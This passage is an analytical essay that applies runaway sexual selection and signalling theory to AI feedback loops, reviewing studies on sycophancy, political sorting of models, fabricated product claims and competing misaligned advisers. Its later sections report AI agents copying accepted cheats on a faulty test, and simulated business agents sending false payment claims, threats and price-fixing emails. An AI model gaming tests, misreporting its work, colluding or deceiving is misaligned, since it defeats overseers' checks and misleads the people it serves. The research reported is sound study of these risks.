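If ν² is 10 and ω² is 25, then α is 0.4, and the females' ideal must be 1.4 times the actual ornament to offset its cost. Now suppose that chance moves the ideal above this line. The ornament starts to grow, and for every unit it grows, the ideal grows by B/G units. If B/G is below 1.4, the ornament catches up and growth stops. If B/G is above 1.4, the ideal moves away faster than the ornament can follow, and the population runs away from the line. The general condition for a runaway is

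B/G > 1 + α

The example below measures sizes in standard deviations of the male ornament. G is 0.4, and the ideal starts one standard deviation above the best size for survival. B is 0.2 in the stable case (B/G = 0.5) and 0.8 in the runaway case (B/G = 2).

| Generation | Ornament (stable) | Females' ideal (stable) | Ornament (runaway) | Females' ideal (runaway) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
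| 50 | 0.66 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 3.83 | 8.65 |
| 200 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 16.4 | 33.9 |

In both cases, the ornament grows by 0.02 in the first generation. By generation 100, growth has slowed to 0.003 per generation in the stable case and sped up to 0.066 in the runaway case.

The ornament reduces an average male's survival by about 2% in the stable case. In the runaway case, the loss is 4% by generation 50 and 25% by generation 100. By generation 200 it would be over 99%, so something the model leaves out would have to stop the process before then. The total number of matings stays the same, because every female mates in every generation whatever the males look like. Males as a group therefore survive less and less without gaining any matings.

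If chance had moved the females' ideal downwards, runaway selection would have shrunk the ornament at the same accelerating rate. Yet real ornaments are nearly always exaggerated. In *Signaling Efficacy Drives the Evolution of Larger Sexual Ornaments by Sexual Selection*, Tazzyman, Iwasa and Pomiankowski (2013) reviewed 148 articles and found 40 species in which mate preferences concerned the size or shape of a body part. In 34 of them, the preference was clearly for exaggeration. They suggest this is because larger ornaments are easier to see. Lande's equations alone would not predict that an audience and a model drift towards dishonesty together, since the two could equally drift towards candour.

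The condition for a runaway is also hard to meet. Uyeda and colleagues consider genetic correlations between ornament and preference of 0.6 to 0.9 to be moderate to high. Even at 0.9, B/G exceeds 1.4 only if inherited variation in the preference is more than 2.4 times that in the ornament. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* includes simulations in which the genetic values evolved over 10,000 generations. With one type of preference, no run met Lande's condition.

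An extravagant ornament does not prove that a runaway occurred, either. Even when the line is stable, a population can drift along it by chance, because every point on it is balanced. Uyeda and colleagues simulated 10,000 pairs of populations for each combination of settings and found that drift could make two populations sexually incompatible within about a thousand generations.

### If choosing has a cost

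Lande assumed that being choosy puts a female at no disadvantage, but searching for the right male may take time or expose her to predators. On the line of equilibria, ornamented males leave no more offspring than plain ones, so choosing them brings a female no benefit to offset that disadvantage. Selection then weakens the preference, and the population moves along the line until it reaches a single point. Mead and Arnold explain that this point sometimes has no preference and no exaggerated ornament. This objection ended much of the early enthusiasm for the theory.

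Later models partly restored the case for runaway selection. If being choosy harms females only slightly, selection against it acts slowly, so a population can run away first and return later, sometimes in an endless cycle. Mead and Arnold report such cycles in three families of model. Choosy females may also get healthier offspring if ornaments indicate good genes, but Mead and Arnold think this benefit is probably small. When they wrote, hardly anyone had measured how strongly selection acts on preferences in nature, so models alone could not settle the matter.

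*Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations* (Bailey and Moore, 2012) offers another reply by letting a female's preference depend on the males she has encountered. The coefficient Ψ measures how much her preference shifts for each unit of ornament she sees. The average preference then moves by B/G + Ψ for every unit the ornament grows, and a runaway starts when this sum exceeds the slope of the line of equilibria. If Ψ is large enough, a runaway can start without a genetic link. The effect persisted when the model included a fitness penalty for choosing.

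Female field crickets, for example, become choosier after hearing attractive songs, which makes Ψ positive. Ψ can also be negative, which means that exposure weakens the preference. Estimates for different populations of one cricket species range from about −0.6 to 0.4.

This version is the most useful for AI, because chatbot users don't pass on their tastes by mating with chatbots. The objection about harm to the chooser also applies to AI. A shopper misled by a sales pitch gets a disappointing product and may become warier. A reader who likes a post with an invented death toll is hardly harmed by the mistake, so there would be less to discourage a taste for such posts.

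### An audience that never changes

El and Zou's 20 simulated readers had the same instructions throughout, and nothing a model wrote could change their taste, so the results are not a runaway. In Lande's terms, B and Ψ were both zero. With the numbers used above and a fixed ideal, the ornament stops growing at 0.71 standard deviations.

The covariance rule predicts a correlated response, like the change in female preference in Lande's model. This response can be large, but the readers' taste does not grow with it.

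Accelerating harm would not prove a runaway either, since a model can suddenly adopt an exploit under a fixed reward. Researchers would have to measure the audience's preferences separately. They could show users the same pairs of messages at each stage of training and check whether their choices changed. Comparing each new model only with its original version could be misleading, because an audience whose taste had moved with the model would strongly favour the new version even if it had no advantage over equally up-to-date rivals.

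Competition between males can also sustain selection for larger weapons. *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition* (Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf, 2021) models males that back down when an opponent has larger weapons. As weapons and bodies evolve to be larger, opponents become more dangerous, which strengthens selection for still larger weapons. In the paper's example, a genetic covariance of 0.4 between weapon size and body size leads to a stable outcome, while 0.8 leads to a runaway.

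Moore and colleagues conclude that every sexual runaway needs a source of selection that evolves. El and Zou's models had no such source, since their opponents in the tests were frozen too. The weapons in Moore and colleagues' model must also be a reliable guide to size, so the model gives little reason to expect a runaway of bluffs, such as invented product features, which are no guide to a product's quality.

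### Users who sort themselves between models

A product's audience can change even if no individual does, because people can switch products. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which Democrats and Republicans choose different models, each model learns from its own users, and the resulting differences affect who chooses each model next.

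The first step is based on an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans. Even when participants earned money for accurate answers, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. Overall, 71% returned to a model they had preferred before.

For the second step, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback about 500 survey questions. One model in each pair had an audience of 90% Democrats, and the other had an audience of 90% Republicans. Each simulated user favoured the answer with the most support in their own party. The researchers then tested each pair on 160 new questions where the parties differ widely.

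| Model | Questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |

Some of these differences could come from randomness in training, because the researchers did not train two copies on feedback from the same mix of users. But in all 15 runs, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats. Qwen's copies also diverged on subjects left out of training.

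Pooling the feedback largely prevented this. In a test with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of new questions when each learned only from its own audience. They disagreed on 16.9% when half the feedback came from the whole population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs that differed only in random seed gave 26.9% and 31.9%. Variation of that size can't explain the fall to 3.8%.

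To connect the steps, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users choosing repeatedly among four models. In each round, a model's political position z moves towards the average position f of its current users, and a weaker pull draws it back to the centre:

change in z = η(f − z) − λz

Suppose that a model's audience shifts by k units for each unit the model moves away from the centre. Small differences between models then grow if

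k > 1 + λ/η

This is Lande's condition with k in place of B/G and λ/η in place of α, which compares the strength of selection through survival with that of selection through preference. Users who choose congenial models correspond to females who choose ornamented males.

In the main simulation, η is 0.05 and λ is 0.01, so k has to exceed 1.2 for the models to move apart. A rough calculation from the simulation's settings puts k at about 1.6, and the models do move apart. If users cared half as much about political fit, k would be about 0.8 and the differences would shrink. The human experiment is compatible with either value, because researchers don't know how large the differences between models seem to users. Törnberg and colleagues likewise find plausible settings on both sides of the boundary.

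Unlike Lande's birds, the simulated users have fixed political views, which limits how extreme the models can become. With these settings, a model settles at 83% of its audience's average position, so it never becomes more extreme than the people using it. The simulation meets the condition that selection changes with the trait, but only because each model's users change.

The evidence from people also does not show the whole loop. Participants chose among existing products, and nobody tested whether they would notice or care about the differences that training had created. A partisan answer need not be false, and the researchers did not measure deception. Pooling the groups' feedback would not reduce flattery or invented figures that appeal to both parties, because every group would reward them.

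### Users whose taste changes

The match to Fisher's process would be closer if using AI changed what people approve of. The persuasion experiments showed that AI can change people's opinions, and someone who comes to believe a false claim may well prefer later answers that repeat it. If a company trained its AI on ratings from such people, the false claim would get more approval as it spread.

However, these experiments covered only part of that loop. The researchers measured beliefs, not whether the conversations changed which answers people would reward next time. People's extra trust in a flattering chatbot is closer to a change in taste, but they may have liked flattery all along.

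If people instead tire of flattery, as the complaints about the GPT-4o update may indicate, Ψ is negative and the audience slows the process.

Researchers could estimate Ψ directly by adapting the cricket studies. They could randomly assign people to use a flattering or a candid chatbot for several weeks, then ask both groups to judge the same new answers. If the people who used the flattering chatbot had become fonder of flattery than the others, Ψ would be positive. For runaway selection, Ψ would also have to be large enough to outweigh whatever holds flattery back, such as bad experiences or a penalty in training.

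### Cheating that spreads between agents

Exposure clearly changes how AI agents behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems with one faulty test. Every correct solution failed that test, and the instructions forbade agents from writing code specifically to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the problem.

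In one experiment, agents worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. What each agent saw depended on what its teammates happened to do, so some of the difference could be because cheating was easier on some problems.

A later experiment avoided this by planting cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. Telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted probably explains Luna's high starting rate, since in another experiment that alone led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

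Approval was part of the cause, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But agents also learned how to cheat from the code. After seeing a cheat, 59 of 172 agents cheated, even though an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw in nearly every case.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the code of six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

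This meets the condition that exposure to a behaviour encourages more of it. But the behaviour spreads by imitation, not through a change in standards. The faulty test rewarded the same code throughout, and the models' weights were fixed. Imitation can spread cheating to every agent, but nothing in the process makes each cheat more extreme than the last, whereas runaway selection makes tails progressively longer.

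The spread also had limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

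A company could turn this imitation into selection by training its next model on accepted work. Each accepted cheat would then both encourage other agents to cheat and enter the training data, so the next model might cheat more from the start. Vaid leaves open whether cheats in a training set would cause lasting misalignment. The faulty test would still be a fixed reward unless the company also used the new model to decide which work to accept. That model's standards could then shift along with the cheating, as the females' ideal does in Lande's model.

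## Signalling contests in which exaggeration becomes cheap

Competition can fill a market with exaggeration even if the audience's taste never changes. A seller who exaggerates takes customers from rivals, and the rivals win them back by exaggerating just as much, so nobody ends up ahead but everyone is still exaggerating. How far this goes depends largely on how much a seller loses by exaggerating. Economists and biologists have studied that question since the 1970s as a problem of signals, which are visible acts or claims that may reveal a quality the audience can't observe directly.

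### What keeps a signal honest

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence showed that education could raise people's pay even if it taught them nothing useful. Suppose an able worker is worth $40,000 more to an employer than a less able one, but employers can't tell them apart. A year of study costs an able student $10,000 in fees and effort, and a less able student $20,000 because the work is harder for them. If employers pay the extra $40,000 only to people with a three-year degree, able students spend $30,000 to gain $40,000. Less able students would have to spend $60,000, so they don't enrol.

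The degree is informative because faking ability would cost a less able student more than they would earn from it. Any requirement between two and four years would have the same effect.

If study became half as expensive for everyone, three years would cost a less able student only $30,000. Less able students would then enrol too, and employers could no longer use the degree to identify able ones. Employers could separate the two groups again by asking for six years, which would cost able students the same $30,000 as before. A signal can therefore still work after it becomes cheaper, provided more of it is required. It fails if the cost becomes the same for everyone, or if senders can't raise the signal any further.

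The biologist Amotz Zahavi made a similar argument about animals in 1975. He proposed that a male's elaborate ornament evolves because it is a burden that only a male in excellent condition could survive. Biologists call this the handicap principle. It differs from runaway selection, in which the ornament need not indicate anything about the male's condition. Alan Grafen's 1990 mathematical model helped make the handicap principle the leading explanation of honest signals.

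Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that the principle is wrong and trace how it became accepted anyway. The principle confuses the cost of sending an honest signal with the cost of faking one. If able students could study for nothing while less able students still had to pay $20,000 a year, the three-year degree would signal ability as well as before, and nobody would pay anything, because the $60,000 total would keep less able students from enrolling. Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, call this kind of cost the potential cost of cheating.

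Evidence from animals fits the correction. According to *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, many studies have failed to find the costly signals that Zahavi and Grafen predicted. Even the peacock's train does not hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster. The paper also points out that a population may never reach an honest equilibrium, even where one exists, and may settle into a partly dishonest one instead.

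Making all advertising expensive does not by itself make it more truthful, because a fee on every advert costs honest and dishonest sellers the same amount. Fining sellers for false claims would penalise only the dishonest ones.

### Job applications written with AI

A cover letter written for a particular job used to take some effort, so employers could treat it as a sign of interest and ability. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) stud
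ies what happened when AI removed most of that effort, using data from Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short online jobs with a bid and a written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with 2.7 million applications.

A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they engaged with the job post. Galdin and Silbert also estimated each worker's effort from the time between opening the job post and applying. This averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT's release. Even so, workers who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

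Employers came to value the signal less. Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved the worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By 2024, the same improvement was worth only a $14.85 cut.

In April 2023, the site introduced a tool that wrote a tailored proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time to write, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Higher scores also no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job well.

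The signal failed even though scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could no longer infer much about the worker from the difference.

None of these proposals had to contain a lie. A tailored letter implies that the applicant read the job post carefully, and AI lets applicants create that impression with little effort. Employers therefore lose information, and a test for false statements would miss that loss. The loss matters because employers on the site receive around 60 applications within a few minutes and struggle to tell good workers from bad, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*.

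To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were about as well off as before, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers. Proposals carried no information in the simulation, but employers still gave them some weight in 2024, so the actual shift was probably smaller.

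*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used 5.8 million applications from eight months of 2023 to measure what happened on the same site when the writing tool arrived. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access.

After the tool launched, the correlation between a letter's tailoring and the chance of a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. People who still wrote their own letters lost part of the benefit. Employers relied more on workers' records instead, and the correlation between reputation and callbacks rose by 22%. Relying on records protects employers from letters that take little effort to write, but it puts good workers who have no record yet at a disadvantage.

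Access to the tool raised a worker's chance of a callback by 5.2%, although Cui and colleagues warn that this estimate is not robust. They found no change in the overall level of interviewing, hiring or wages. If both results are right, the gain was positional, meaning that workers with the tool got callbacks that would otherwise have gone to workers without it. The advantage would presumably have disappeared if everyone had received the tool.

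Other studies suggest that AI's effect on hiring depends on who uses it best. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews. The improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a model to show that giving applicants AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. It might reduce them if more able applicants also get more out of the AI.

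Cui and colleagues' data offer weak evidence that editing is becoming a new signal of effort. Most workers submitted the AI's draft almost unchanged, but those who had previously written better letters spent longer editing it. When the same worker spent one standard deviation longer than usual, the chance of an offer rose by 0.29 percentage points, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. Workers may also edit more carefully when a job suits them, which could explain some of the increase.

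### Two sellers competing for the same customers

A small model shows why everyone adopts a positional advantage even though it can't last. Two sellers, A and B, offer equally good products to a fixed number of customers. They exaggerate by amounts a and b, and A's share of the market is

share of A = ½ + k(a − b)

The number k measures how strongly customers respond to exaggeration. Exaggerating by a costs A an amount (c/2)a², which could represent the effort of writing or the risk of getting caught. If the whole market is worth 1, A's payoff is

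payoff of A = ½ + k(a − b) − (c/2)a²

As A exaggerates more, its share rises at a rate of k and its penalty rises at a rate of ca. The best amount is where the two rates are equal, at a = k/c. B's choice does not affect this, because b only shifts A's payoff by an amount that does not depend on a. B faces the same problem and also chooses k/c.

If A exaggerates first and B stays honest, A's share rises by k²/c. The exaggeration costs half of that gain, leaving a net gain of k²/(2c). Once B exaggerates too, both shares return to one half but both sellers still bear the cost, so each is k²/(2c) worse off than when both were honest. Neither benefits from stopping alone, because it would lose k²/c in market share and save only half as much in costs.

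With k = 0.1, making exaggeration cheaper has these effects:

| Cost c | Exaggeration by each seller | First mover's share | First mover's net gain | Share once both exaggerate | Each seller's loss once both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.5 | 55% | 2.5 points | 50% | 2.5 points |
| 0.10 | 1 | 60% | 5 points | 50% | 5 points |
| 0.05 | 2 | 70% | 10 points | 50% | 10 points |

Each time c halves, sellers exaggerate twice as much, and their total spending on exaggeration rises. Language models plausibly lower c a great deal, because a company no longer has to pay someone to write a hundred versions of a pitch.

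El and Zou's test against a frozen opponent measures the first mover's gain in share, k²/c. It can't measure the model's gain after its rivals have trained too, which is zero in this contest. The test does measure the exaggeration correctly, because a seller exaggerates by k/c whether or not the rival has responded. In the market's final state, any harm would therefore come with no gain in share.

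Even the first mover can exaggerate a lot and gain little. The ratio of exaggeration to share gained is 1/k, so it is largest when customers barely respond. Making text easier to produce doesn't change this ratio, but it can make heavy exaggeration worthwhile when the reward is tiny. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.05, a first mover exaggerates by 2 units and gains 20 percentage points of share. With k = 0.02 and c = 0.01, it exaggerates by the same 2 units and gains only 4 points.

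The model leaves out a good deal. El and Zou's training did not penalise their models for inventing things, so the amount of training, rather than c, limited the exaggeration. Real customers may also leave the market after enough disappointments, which would hurt both sellers. And some apparent exaggeration attracts people who do benefit from the product.

A penalty reduces exaggeration, as Spence's condition predicts. If each unit of exaggeration also brings a fine of f, the seller's best amount falls to (k − f)/c, and to zero once f is at least k. Then neither seller exaggerates or pays a fine, and both are better off than in the contest without fines. Firms that would never give up exaggeration alone may therefore have good reason to support a rule that binds them all.

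### Brands competing for an AI's recommendation

Many people now ask a chatbot which product to buy, so companies have begun to write product descriptions that appeal to chatbots. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested what happens when several brands do this at once. They gave three commercial language models lists of ten skincare products with the same ingredients, price and rating. One product in each list came from a well-known brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented names.

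When the descriptions were neutral, the models recommended the well-known brand every time. Chu and Hou then added fabricated clinical evidence to some of the unknown brands' descriptions. The last column below shows the recommendations that the well-known brand lost, divided equally among the brands whose descriptions included this evidence.

| Unknown brands making the claims | Well-known brand's share of recommendations | Average share per brand making the claims |
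|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | n/a |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

This matches the main prediction of the two-seller contest: the first brand to make the claims gains a great deal, then loses nearly all of that gain when the others copy it. In a test with one optimised brand and nine ordinary ones, fabricated evidence would have appeared to add 80 points of market share.

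Chu and Hou compare the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the unknown brands started with no recommendations and finished slightly ahead, at least before any costs. Chu and Hou also stress that brands without the claims received no recommendations while others were using them, but the first row shows that these brands would have received none anyway.

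The results also separate two harms that the simple contest treats as one, the spread of false descriptions and the recommendation of falsely described products. When one brand fabricated evidence, the models recommended a product with fabricated evidence about 80% of the time. When nine brands did so, this happened only 6% of the time, although there were nine times as many false descriptions. With nine products making similar claims, the models seem to have defaulted to the familiar brand, and may not have detected the fabrication. This default would not protect shoppers in a market without a familiar brand, or if the familiar brand began to fabricate evidence too.

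The audience consisted entirely of language models, and the researchers wrote the claims themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how far real companies would go. It does suggest that the temptation to invent evidence is greatest when products are identical, because that is when invented evidence helped most. When an unknown brand had clearly better specifications than the well-known one, the models chose it about 97% of the time without any invented evidence.

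### Audiences that check and remember

Competition can also make sellers more honest, if a false claim is likely to cost them more than it earns. Suppose a false claim brings in $5, but there is a 2% chance that the customer finds out and takes $300 of future business elsewhere. The expected loss is $6, so the seller is better off not lying. Without rivals, the customer would have nowhere else to go, and the same lie would be profitable. Honest sellers never bear this cost, so a good reputation system need not make honesty expensive.

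Audiences may also distrust claims that sound too good. In Chu and Hou's experiments, moderately strong claims of clinical evidence led Claude Sonnet to prefer an unknown brand 55% of the time, but more aggressive claims lowered this to 9%. For GPT-4o-mini, the more aggressive claims raised the rate from 69% to 93%. Whether a seller learns restraint or learns to overclaim could therefore depend on which model it is trained against.

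Neither reputation nor suspicion requires any seller to have good intentions. Some theorists have recently examined whether competition between AI systems with bad intentions could give a user everything a well-intentioned system would.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) models a single AI whose goal differs from its user's. The AI knows the answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and tries to get the user to answer "yes" as often as possible. The user tries to answer correctly and knows the rule the AI uses to choose its advice.

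Suppose the true answer to a question is "yes" 30% of the time. The AI can recommend "yes" whenever that is correct and also in three-sevenths of the cases where the answer is "no". A recommendation of "yes" is then right exactly half the time, which is just enough for the user to follow it. The user ends up with the right answer 70% of the time, the same as if they had ignored the AI and always answered "no".

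Yachbes and Tardos prove that this holds for any number of questions whose answers are independent. If the answers are related, the user may benefit, but can never do more than 1.5 times as well as without the AI. In their examples, the user does at most about 1.26 times as well.

### When differing AI systems give honest advice

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that several misaligned AIs can serve a user much better than one. In one example, a doctor consults medical AIs sponsored by different drug companies. Each AI's goal is partly to help patients get better and partly to promote its sponsor's drug. If the biases towards different drugs cancel out, the AIs' goals average out to the doctor's, although no single AI shares the doctor's goal.

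In general, let u(a, y) be how good choice a is for the user when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how good it is for the provider of AI number i. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The main assumption is that some weighted average of the providers' goals comes within ε of the user's goal in every case:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + s − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

The weights wᵢ can't be negative and add up to 1, and s is a constant. Mathematicians describe this by saying that the user's goal lies close to the convex hull of the providers' goals. Let U* be the average result that a perfectly aligned AI would give the user. The theorem is that in every equilibrium between the providers,

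user's average result ≥ U* − 2ε

To prove this, suppose the user's result is more than 2ε worse than it would be with a perfectly aligned AI. Any provider could switch to that AI's policy, and the user would then follow the provider's advice and gain more than 2ε. Since the weighted average of the providers' goals tracks the user's goal to within ε, the switch would also raise that average. At least one provider would therefore gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

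Collina and colleagues prove this for two kinds of user. The first consults all the AIs, and the guarantee holds if a perfectly aligned AI could teach this user the best choice. The second tries the AIs for a while and then commits to the most useful one, as a company might when signing a contract. The guarantee for the second user doesn't require that condition.

Both versions require the user to know how each AI behaves and to respond as well as possible. Such a user may receive too little information, but lies never fool them, because they know how often each AI lies and discount its advice accordingly. El and Zou's simulated shoppers did not have this knowledge.

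The assumption about goals also fails for sellers who care only about sales. Suppose a product is worth 1 to the buyer if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Each seller receives 1 for a sale either way, so any average of the sellers' goals gives a working product and a broken one the same value. The error ε is then at least one half, and the guarantee falls to U* − 1. This is never above zero, so the buyer isn't guaranteed any positive value.

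A full refund would fix this. If sellers kept the money only when the product worked, their combined payoff would equal the buyer's benefit, and the theorem's assumption about goals would hold exactly. So the result gives some support to refunds, guarantees and payment by results, but little to competition for approval that buyers give before they can judge the product.

Collina and colleagues mention an earlier theorem showing that competition forces rivals with directly opposed interests to reveal everything. The theorem assumes that the listener has a different best choice for every possible state of the world. That assumption fails for a shopper who has two products to choose from and many things to learn about each.

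One study tested whether differing goals can average out by comparing language models' answers to opinion surveys with those of real people. A weighted combination of models matched people's opinions better than any single model did. This is encouraging, but commercial interests may not average out the way survey answers do. Ten AI companies might have different politics and still all profit from keeping users online for longer.

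*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users with different goals. It assumes that each provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and that each user's goal is roughly a weighted combination of the providers' parts for that user. If providers can give each user a different policy, then in every equilibrium every user does nearly as well as they would with a perfectly aligned AI that has the information all the providers share.

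If each provider has to use one policy for everybody, this guarantee can fail completely. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same fact. The first provider earns 1 if Ann learns it and acts on it, but earns 2 if Ben gives up and does nothing. The second provider has the same preferences with the names reversed. A public answer would inform both users, so each provider would gain 1 and lose 2 by giving it. Both providers therefore stay silent, and neither user learns the fact. With private answers, the first provider would tell Ann and the second would tell Ben.

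A stronger assumption restores the guarantee for a single public policy. It requires each provider's payoff to be roughly a weighted sum of the users' benefits, and one policy, such as revealing everything, to be best for all users. In tests with survey data, the errors were about 40% larger under this assumption than under the weaker one.

This favourable view of personalisation conflicts with the experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot used what it knew about people to identify those who would reward harmful advice. The two differ mainly in their users. In the theorem, each user can work out which AI would serve them best and will switch to it, but a person who likes hearing that a relapse is a good idea may compare several chatbots and choose the worst one.

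### Misleading emails between rival businesses

Long-running competition between AI agents gives some idea of how they behave when rivals can remember them. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* examined 20 simulations in which agents ran competing vending-machine businesses for a year. The agents bought stock, set prices and exchanged emails. They were told to make a profit and were told nothing about honesty or deception. The experiment used the models as released, without further training.

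Of 2,583 emails, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to fix prices. About 65% of these misaligned emails made false claims, most often that a payment or delivery had already taken place. Another 21% or so involved collusion on prices. The researchers checked factual claims against the simulation's records.

It is hard to say how much of this was deliberate. The researchers had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails, and only 33 summaries confirmed a bad intention, mostly to collude. None of the 131 summaries for emails with false claims confirmed one. Yet the agent could have looked up the transaction in all 137 false claims about payments, and in 73% of these cases it had read the relevant ledger within the previous simulated day. Careless record-keeping may explain much of this, although a summary can leave out an intention to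 deceive.

Memory seems to have both encouraged and discouraged dishonesty. Agents that had recently received a misaligned email from a particular rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. A seller's dishonesty can therefore provoke more dishonesty instead of driving business away. But the odds of a misaligned email also fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year. This could mean that agents settled into more honest relationships, but the researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as agents scheming less towards the end. Agents running low on stock also sent more misaligned emails, which fits the idea that desperation makes lying more rewarding.

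More capable models were not detectably more or less honest. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across 13 models, but with so few models, a correlation with capability would have to exceed roughly 0.55 to be distinguishable from chance. Capability was ranked by the profit each model made running a business alone, so the comparison doesn't show whether lying helped any model beat a rival.

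The simulation also does not show that competition caused the dishonesty. It had no comparison group of agents that emailed each other while working towards a shared profit, and such agents might have misreported their payments just as often. Running the same businesses with pooled profits would show how many of the false claims depend on having a rival.
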